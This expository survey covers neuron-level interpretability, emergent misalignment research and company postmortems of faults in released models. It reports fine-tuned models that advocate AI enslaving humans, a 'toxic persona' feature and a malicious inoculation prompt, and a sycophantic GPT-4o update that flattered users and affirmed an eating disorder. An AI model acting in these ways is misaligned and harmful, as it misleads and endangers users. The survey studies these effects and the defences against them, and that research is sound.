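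The paper's abstract says that syntax and semantics dissociate under ablation, but the tests only involve retrieving similar sentences. The researchers did not remove either subspace and check whether the model lost its ability to handle grammar or meaning. They also did not do this with their image models, where they separated what a picture shows from its artistic style. The results show that the two kinds of information can be read separately, but the models may not use them separately.

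### The return to single neurons

Because of superposition, many researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that single neurons are easier to understand than most of the field had believed. They found that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce, and they traced a model's computations directly through its neurons.

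*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Cammarata in October 2026, makes a broader claim. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, splits each neuron into two halves, its positive and negative activations. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He thinks that many neurons that appear to mix unrelated concepts started with a single concept and expanded from it during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how he treats weak activations and what he counts as a single job.

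*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when a prompt asks who wrote one of the Gospels, so it contributes the same thing on unrelated topics. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

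A neuron with a clear function is not a module for an ability. Deleting the "John" neuron might affect answers about both computer security and the Bible, and neither subject depends on it alone. Engineers also have to deal with the number of neurons involved. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse and predictable units. Its sparsity figures come from one model, where keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected blocks of each layer raised the loss by just 2.9 per cent.

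inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by a pseudonymous author, applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models are therefore sparser in proportion, yet an engineer has more neurons to examine for each token.

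testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that one purpose of interpretability is to explain how models behave in unexpected situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not cover the unusual prompt that causes an error.

### Which disagreements are real

The three modularity studies differ in almost every part of their design.

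| Study | Networks | Possible modules | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Six language models, 24 to 123 billion parameters | The 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution | Replace activations with those from the partner problem |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Three language models, 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | The 2% of neurons with the highest share of activity | Set activations to zero |
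| Saha and colleagues, small networks | Recurrent networks with 256 neurons | Sets of neurons and subspaces | Set a block to zero |
| Saha and colleagues, language models | Three language models, up to 1.5 billion parameters | Sets of neurons and subspaces | Retrieve similar sentences |

Han and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues chose neurons in different ways, which explains much of their apparent disagreement about whether different kinds of reasoning have their own neurons. A neuron with an average activation of 1 in each of four domains has a share of 0.25 in each, so it does not count as selective. It can still rank highly for a physical task if its activation changes from 1.2 to 0.8 when the right answer changes from "floats" to "sinks", and that change affects the model's answer. The two methods can therefore classify the same neuron differently without either being wrong.

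In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also found that the separation weakened when they disrupted more neurons. Disrupting the top 1 per cent of neurons for a domain did 4.7 times as much damage within that domain as to other domains. For the top 5 per cent, the ratio was only 2.6. Armstrong and colleagues removed 2 per cent, and their ratios for subjects fall in roughly the same range. The experiments are too different for a precise comparison, but a set of the most important 0.1 per cent will naturally look more specialised than a set 20 times as large.

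Armstrong and colleagues say that separate neurons develop only where the training data can be told apart by its tokens. But Han and colleagues found partly separate neurons for physical and social reasoning, which both use ordinary English. The social result is weak, but the physical one is still hard to reconcile with Armstrong and colleagues' rule. Running the attribution method on academic subjects in the same three models would help settle this. If the subjects separated clearly, the rule would be wrong. If they did not, the kind of computation a task needs would probably matter more than its topic.

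Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks show that a module can exist without its own neurons. Armstrong and colleagues therefore go beyond the evidence when they conclude from the absence of selective neurons that subjects cannot be detached from one another. To test that conclusion, researchers would have to look in a language model for a subspace whose removal damages one subject and spares the others.

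### From an ability to one wrong answer

Suppose Qwen2.5-32B gets a subtraction wrong. It has about 1.8 million MLP neurons, and a list of those involved in a subtraction task would contain about 1,770. The list would narrow an engineer's search by a factor of a thousand, but the engineer would still know only that the mistake involved arithmetic, not which neurons contributed too much or too little. In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found that failed sums differed from correct ones mainly in a slightly weaker combined effect of many neurons, so there may be no single faulty neuron to find.

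The lists also describe how the model gets answers right, rather than how it gets them wrong. Han and colleagues calculated attributions only from problems for which the model answered both versions correctly. A wrong answer may begin outside the module, for example if the model misreads a number before it reaches the arithmetic neurons. To find such an error, an engineer would need to check what one module passes to another, which none of the three studies measured.

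The engineer doesn't need a module to apply attribution to a single mistake. They could pair the failed problem with a similar one that the model gets right, rank the neurons by attribution, and patch the highest-ranked ones to see whether the answer changes. As with the sums repaired from matched problems, a successful patch would show where the answer can be corrected, but not where the error began.

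Modules are more useful for limiting the side effects of a repair. An engineer who changes a few language neurons can reasonably expect little damage to reasoning, since Han and colleagues measured an average loss of less than half a point. But the engineer would still have to test abilities that seem unrelated, because a change to code neurons might harm mathematics. A larger repair is also riskier. When Han and colleagues disrupted the top 5 per cent of neurons for a task in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy in other domains fell by almost 17 points.

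Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so an engineer may be able to follow how the model reaches an answer even though no single neuron determines it.

An engineer has a better starting point with access to a version of the model without the fault. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had introduced. The method detects changes between two versions, so it is much less help with a mistake that the original model already made.

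## Fine-tuning on insecure code that changes a model's general behaviour

Fine-tuning can introduce behaviour that nobody intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model also gave illegal advice and asserted that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means in conflict with human values. No component had broken and the training had achieved its purpose, so testing only the model's coding would not have revealed the problem.

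### Six thousand insecure answers and eight questions

The training set contained 6,000 requests for help with code. Each answer consisted only of code with a security vulnerability, without any comment or warning. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code in more than 80 per cent of new coding tasks, whereas the original model rarely did.

The researchers then asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100, once for agreement with human values and once for coherence. The researchers discarded answers with a coherence score below 50 and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for human values. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time and the original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent. The rate depends heavily on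 the choice of questions, and in their first paper on the effect, from 2025, the same team found only 6 per cent on a wider set of 48 questions.

Three controls narrowed down the cause. Models trained in the same way on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for example to teach a class. A third group, trained to comply with harmful requests, did comply but did not show the same misalignment on harmless questions. The insecure-code models usually still refused harmful requests, so emergent misalignment is different from a loss of safety training.

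The teaching control is the most informative because it kept the code the same and changed only the apparent reason for writing it. Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on the assistant's perceived intent. They also found the effect without code, by training models on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil. These sequences often included numbers such as 666. In this experiment, the effect was strongest when the evaluation questions had the same format as the training examples.

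### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The insecure-code dataset has no examples of how the model should behave when nobody asks for code, so two quite different models would fit it with the same loss. One has learned only to write insecure code in answer to coding requests, and otherwise behaves as before. The other has changed in general and now behaves like an assistant that harms its users. Something other than the loss must determine which of them fine-tuning produces.

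One proposed answer is that the general change is easier to reach. Suppose fine-tuning can adjust two weights, both starting at zero. Weight *g* affects harmful behaviour everywhere, and weight *n* affects it only in code:

change in code = 3*g* + *n*

change elsewhere = 3*g*

If the training data require a change of 6 in code, the squared error is (3*g* + *n* − 6)². Its derivative with respect to *g* is always three times that with respect to *n*, so training moves *g* three times as far and stops at *g* = 1.8 and *n* = 0.6. Behaviour outside code then changes by 5.4, although no training example required it. The purely narrow solution, *g* = 0 and *n* = 6, fits the data just as well but needs a weight change about three times as large. Some versions of this account add that the general solution is more stable, meaning that small disturbances to the weights do less to undo it.

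The account depends on the model already having something like *g*. Pre-training could supply it, because a model that predicts text from many kinds of author has to represent what kind of author is writing. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) summarises the idea that an assistant that inserts vulnerabilities is probably malicious in other ways too. On this account, training on the insecure code strengthens the representation of a malicious author, which influences every answer. If the user asked for the vulnerabilities, the request explains them, so the model can learn to produce the code without this change.

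*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a rival explanation for a related problem, in which fine-tuning weakens safety training. It argues that the first training steps may not affect safe behaviour, but the curvature of the loss then turns later steps towards weights on which safety depends. On this view, optimisation can cause the damage even if the training examples imply nothing about character.

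### Can training find the narrow solution?

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule to try to reach the narrow solution, but no run produced clearly better general behaviour with a similar or lower training loss. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) instead mixed safe examples from other subjects into the harmful training data. The models learned the harmful task about as well as without them but became much less misaligned elsewhere. In the two-weight example, the added examples require 3*g* to be zero, which leaves only *n* to fit the code. The narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary fine-tuning seems not to find it unless the data rule out the general one.

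A team at OpenAI found indirect evidence that the general change uses something the model already has. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. When the score favoured wrong answers in one subject, the model became broadly misaligned. A single number per answer carries far less information than a written example, so it could hardly teach a malicious character from nothing. (Badly chosen rewards can also change the behaviour of a released product.)

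Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same text twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful. The differences between the two sets of activations gave a subspace of four directions for each of four subjects. These subspaces had an average overlap score of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

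Nadaf then removed the shared subspace from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the subspace to a model with no harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. However, removing the subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow harmful task, so the experiment shows that this training relies on the subspace, but not that a model could learn the task without it.

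Two of Nadaf's other results, both from a single model, bear on the competing explanations. A fixed amount of bad data caused more misalignment when it was spread over four subjects than the separate effects would predict. This fits the idea that the data act as evidence about character, since bad advice on several subjects is stronger evidence of a bad adviser than bad advice on one. The second result is that the loss curved about seven times as steeply along the directions Nadaf associated with persona as along random ones, with no flat direction along which the model could drift freely. A small weight change can have a large effect along a steep direction, so this result fits the claim that the general solution is small better than the claim that it is stable.

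*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested whether harmful behaviour in different subjects depends on the same weights. It identified weights involved in harmful behaviour in one subject and deleted them before fine-tuning. The deletion reduced emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on that subject, and often on others, while largely preserving the model's general usefulness.

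### Comparing a model before and after training

To see what changed inside the model, researchers can compare it with the original, as Shone and Dunlap did neuron by neuron. The difficulty is that fine-tuning changes a great many activations slightly. Sparse autoencoders help by expressing each list of activations *x* as a sum of a few features:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, *dᵢ* is the direction for feature *i*, and *fᵢ* is how active the feature is. Researchers train the autoencoder to reconstruct *x* accurately while keeping almost all the *fᵢ* at zero. One autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features, of which 64 are active at a time. Researchers have to interpret what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most.

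Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from the model's pre-training. They then recorded each feature's average activation on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and selected the 1,000 features that had increased most. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they added each feature's direction to the activations:

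*x*′ = *x* + *α* *dᵢ*

The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses the feature. The researchers adjusted *α* so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent.

Ten features affected misalignment most strongly. The strongest was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the others were related to sarcasm, including one for deliberately bad advice. The increase in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in this experiment.

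The researchers concluded that pre-training teaches a model many personas, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the ones that make such answers likely. Some of the reasoning models they trained with reinforcement learning mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. Models fine-tuned on insecure code more often expressed a wish for control, while those fine-tuned on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. No single feature reproduced any model's full pattern of misalignment.

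### Persona features in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four open models. To rule out changes caused only by learning about a subject, they compared a model trained on harmful advice with one trained on good advice in the same field. Features for jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's restrictions), sarcasm and manipulation had increased, while features for refusal and for the assistant's identity had decreased.

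About a fifth of the features the researchers chose for testing could cause misalignment. One feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. In three models, the researchers also tested random features from the same list of changes, and these almost never caused misalignment. They could also reduce misalignment by changing features, which were not always "bad" ones. For example, strengthening a Llama feature for the assistant's role reduced the misalignment rate after harmful medical training from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent.

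Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features. They found fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking political commentary. These pages probably resemble the models' pre-training data, which is not public, but this does not prove that such pages created the features.

Fine-tuning models on the pages themselves mostly made them incoherent. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 per cent, in a model that was incoherent 32 per cent of the time. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Training on these raised the rate to about 10 per cent with little incoherence. Harmful subject matter alone is therefore not enough. It may have to appear as an assistant's answer, or in a style typical of language models, but we cannot tell which from this experiment.

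### Is there one shared direction?

A simpler method than an autoencoder is to subtract a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones, which gives a single direction. In 2025 Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had similar directions, mostly with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Subtracting each activation's component along such a direction could reduce misalignment.

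In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the similarity depends on the format of the data. They compared copies of the same model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, insecure code or unpopular aesthetic preferences. They also rewrote some of the conversations as short computer functions with the same content.

| Original model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
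|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The difference also affected behaviour. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.3 per cent. Applying a repair from one fine-tuned model to another could therefore make the problem worse.

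These results may be compatible with Nadaf's, even though code was one of the four subjects in the shared subspace. Nadaf found that subspace before any harmful training, by describing the speaker as reckless, whereas Li and colleagues measured what training had changed. A model may have a common representation of recklessness that insecure code affects less directly than bad advice does. Subspaces with several directions can also overlap when their main directions differ.

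Other evidence suggests that the models share part of the mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by how much they contributed to each model's direction. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every fine-tuned model it examined.

### How little training restores normal behaviour

If a small general change causes the misalignment, another might reverse it. Wang and colleagues continued training their misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent after 35 steps of four examples each. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to the original fault, reduced them to 0.5 per cent. The researchers call the result of this corrective fine-tuning emergent re-alignment.

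The correction did not fully reverse the earlier training. The model corrected with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one corrected with secure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level after 180 steps. Someone who checked only the eight questions might conclude too early that the model was back to normal.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) questioned how general the quick recovery is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, and then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to restore normal behaviour, and the model resisted the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become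 misaligned again. The GPT-4o result came from different data and a different model, so this does not refute it, but the same check on response length would make it more convincing.

Rao and colleagues also tracked a sudden turn in the direction of the weight change, which earlier work had reported as an internal sign of misalignment. The turn appeared during the first round of training but not in later rounds, so it is not a reliable warning sign.

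### Remedies during training

Preventing the change may be better than correcting it afterwards, and one step is to check the training data. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, but only at 75 per cent for insecure code. The toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5 per cent bad data, when no misaligned answers had yet appeared in the tests.

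When the harmful examples have to stay in the training data, the best-supported remedy is to mix in ordinary instructions. *In-Training Defenses* compared this with several penalties for moving too far from the original model. Most of the penalties reduced emergent misalignment, but they were very sensitive to their settings. Mixing in ordinary instructions was the only approach that consistently let the model learn the narrow task on all four datasets. Adding too many made the answers less coherent, but selecting which ones to add avoided this problem, and as little as 5 per cent extra data was then enough.

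Another method is inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and remove it when the model is in use. Like the request for teaching material, the instruction gives a reason for the bad answers that does not apply in general. The misalignment may remain, however, and reappear when a user's instructions resemble the one from training.

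*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested both approaches on GPT-4.1, using the aesthetic preferences dataset. Adding examples of the model reporting on itself worked better than ordinary instructions or inoculation prompting. Combining these self-reports with inoculation prompting also reduced how much misalignment returned under similar instructions. But the largest mixture required 50 per cent more training examples, while inoculation prompting required no extra examples.

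Where the intervention takes place also matters. Nadaf's removal of the persona subspace worked when applied to activations during training. Removing the same subspace from the weight updates had no effect, with rates of 26.6 and 26.7 per cent with and without it. Editing the weights after training did not work either. (A more drastic option is to route updates to chosen weights from the beginning.)

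### Weak effects and a disputed measure

Emergent misalignment does not appear in every model. Betley and colleagues found almost none in GPT-4o-mini and very little in GPT-3.5. They argue in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that only capable models infer malicious intent from the data. But Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between model size and emergent misalignment.

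The researchers measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and excluded questions about the subject of the training data. Like the rewrite score for edited facts, the shift for each kind is the rise in its rate as a share of the largest possible rise. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's near-zero shift may reflect the training more than the model's character, because in 48 of its 64 layers the researchers' LoRA training could not change the part that moves information between tokens. Ministral's high score may come partly from a general loss of ability.

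Nadaf failed to reproduce the result of the most important original control. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time after training on the same code presented as teaching material. The expected difference did appear in the first training step, which pushed the model slightly more towards misaligned answers when the code was not presented as teaching material. The rates are low enough that this may be a weak test, but the result leaves the role of intent less certain in small models than in GPT-4o.

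The standard measure of misalignment is also open to question. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, a paper from 2026, reports that training on harmless but unusual aesthetic preferences led to misaligned answers 5.9 per cent of the time, compared with 4.0 per cent for explicitly misaligned code in another study. This may mean that malicious data are unnecessary, or that the AI judge counts some odd answers as misaligned. Li and colleagues scored 200 answers themselves and found a correlation of only about 0.6 with an AI judge's scores.

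The eight original questions also fail to detect many changes in behaviour. In the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 on those questions, but it made the models' answers more discriminatory, by an average of 0.18. The rate tracks the overall size of a change fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour.

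### Where the cause lies

Experiments that add and remove directions give good evidence that those directions can control misalignment, but not that the misalignment began there. Vetter and colleagues could suppress it either by weakening a feature for megalomania or by strengthening one for polite uncertainty, yet a lack of polite uncertainty is unlikely to have caused it. The same problem arises with truthfulness, which Wang and Veitch could improve through several unrelated attention heads.

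The cause is easier to find in the training data and in what the model had learned beforehand. Li and colleagues used only the original model to predict which questions would receive evil answers after fine-tuning. They measured how far its activations on each of 822 questions lay from its average activations on the harmful training data. The closer a question was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. Rewriting the training examples in another format, without changing their content, roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers.

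Li and colleagues argue that this also counts against a complete change of character. When they instructed models to be evil, the answers did not vary consistently with distance. The objection is reasonable against the strongest version of the persona account, but a persona could become more active on some questions than on others. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) defends a more moderate version, arguing that the changed behaviour is coherent across situations and leaves general abilities intact, unlike an accumulation of separate errors.

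An engineer with only the finished model might find a direction that controls the behaviour and still not know why it had become active. With the original model and the training data too, the engineer could check which features had become more active, see which examples activated them, and retrain without those examples to test whether they caused the change.

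## Tracing faults in released models

A company that releases a model usually keeps the model's earlier versions, its training data and the software that runs it, so engineers can compare versions and undo changes. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have taken between a few days and several months to trace faults in their products. In the cases they have described, the cause was a change to the training, the instructions or the software around the model, and engineers did not have to identify a faulty neuron to find it.

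### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. Users soon complained that it had become sycophantic, praising and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT, when asked, wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness.

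Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

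Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which try a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results were generally good, but none of the offline tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. This was weak evidence that the model was behaving well, because the test's measures included thumbs-up clicks, which the update had trained the model to earn.

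Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were not explicitly checking for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users' reactions were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good.

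### Changes that do harm only together

Each of the changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but such changes can still cause harm together. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 3 points above a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the difference 2 points towards the flattering answer. The candid answer leads by 1 point with either change alone, but with both the flattering answer leads by 1 point, and training reinforces the flattering answer.

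Testing each change alone would therefore reveal no fault. But if either one were removed from the finished update, the fault would disappear, and that change would look fully responsible. The same can happen with components inside a network.

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and reported no experiment in which it retrained the model with one change left out. The rollback shows only that the cause lay somewhere in the update, not how much the feedback reward contributed or whether the other changes were necessary. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and did not mention a combination of changes.

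### Three faults in the software that runs Claude

In August and early September 2025, some users found that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this entirely to the systems that run the models, so the weights could have been sound even though the answers were bad.

| Fault | Began | Models confirmed to be affected | What users could see | Fix or rollback |
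|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers, often repeatedly for the same user | From 4 September |
| Wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | 2 September |
| Bug in choosing the next token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5 | A prompt that worked once and failed the next time | 4 September |

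The routing fault sent short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. At first it affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some users had persistent trouble while others had none.

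A wrong setting affected servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for AI, and occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely.

The token-choice bug had a longer history. Parts of the software calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers and others with 32-bit numbers. In the 16-bit format, 0.4001 and 0.4005 round to the same value, so two parts of the calculation can rank the same tokens differently, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had been hiding another bug. In that second bug, a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together.

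The faults overlapped and affected different models at different rates, so users' reports looked like random deterioration. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, more than three weeks after the routing fault began, so their timing was misleading too. Anthropic's usual tests had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

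Specific symptoms and separate rollbacks helped the engineers tell the faults apart. They also reproduced the token-choice bug in a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs but correct ones on ordinary processors, which pointed to the way the TPU software carried out the operation. The bug was still hard to study because turning on debugging tools could change its behavior. Anthropic had identified the causes and deployed a fix for each by 12 September, according to its *Model output quality* (2025).

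The engineers could not reproduce the token-choice bug on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the change there as a precaution. Engineers can therefore remove a possible fault by rolling back a change without learning whether the fault existed.

### A reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI later traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to one particular reward. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, "goblin" appeared 175 per cent more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52 per cent more often. The habit grew in later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the first real clue was a setting that let users choose a "Nerdy" personality. Answers given with this setting made up 2.5 per cent of the total but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. They mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, per answer, as all other answers did.

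The Nerdy personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which could have explained the pattern by itself. To check whether training contributed, the engineers took answers to the same task, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without, and compared the scores each reward signal had given them. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favour the answers with those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. Because the answers were to the same task, the difference is unlikely to have come from the subject matter. The comparison also requires no retraining.

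The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI thinks the habit spread when it reused the model's answers for fine-tuning, because the reward had made goblins more common in those answers. The engineers found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

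OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the engineers found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming agent, to discourage these mentions.

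This is stronger evidence about a reward than OpenAI had published for the sycophantic update, but it does not show how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from the reused answers. To measure that, the company would have to train otherwise identical models, one without the reward and one without the reused answers.

### Separating prompt, software, reward, data and weights

Removing one change at a time takes much less compute when it requires no training. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again describes three overlapping causes. On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning. From 26 March a bug repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April the company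 added an instruction to keep answers short.

Programmers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's developer interface were unaffected, so the engineers could concentrate on the product built around the models. They removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a wider range of tests than before the release. On one test, the instruction about length lowered the performance of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3 per cent. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

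Such a small loss is easy to miss. If a model passes 70 per cent of its tasks, an engineer needs roughly 1,900 independent tasks per version to tell a drop of 3 percentage points from chance, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

The five places where a fault can lie call for different comparisons:

| Place | Example | Evidence that would point there |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The limit on answer length in Claude Code | The fault goes away when engineers remove the line and keep everything else |
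| Serving software | The token-choice bug | The same weights and prompt work properly on other servers or with the old software |
| Reward | The Nerdy personality | The reward favours answers with the fault over similar answers without it, and retraining without the reward prevents it |
| Data | Reused answers that mention goblins | Retraining without those examples prevents the fault |
| Weights | The deleted super weight in Llama-7B | Restoring the old weights removes the fault while the prompt and software stay the same |

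Bad rewards and bad data also affect a model by changing its weights, so restoring an old model removes their effects without showing which was responsible. Comparing the features active in the two versions, as in the studies of fine-tuning on insecure code, can suggest what the training changed. Retraining with one change removed is a more direct test, but it can mislead when changes interact, and testing every combination of five changes would take 32 training runs.

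### Influence functions

If engineers suspect the training data, they cannot retrain a model once for each of millions of examples. Influence functions are a way to estimate what would happen if they did. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula for the influence of a training example *z* on the model's loss for some other text *z*′:

influence = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

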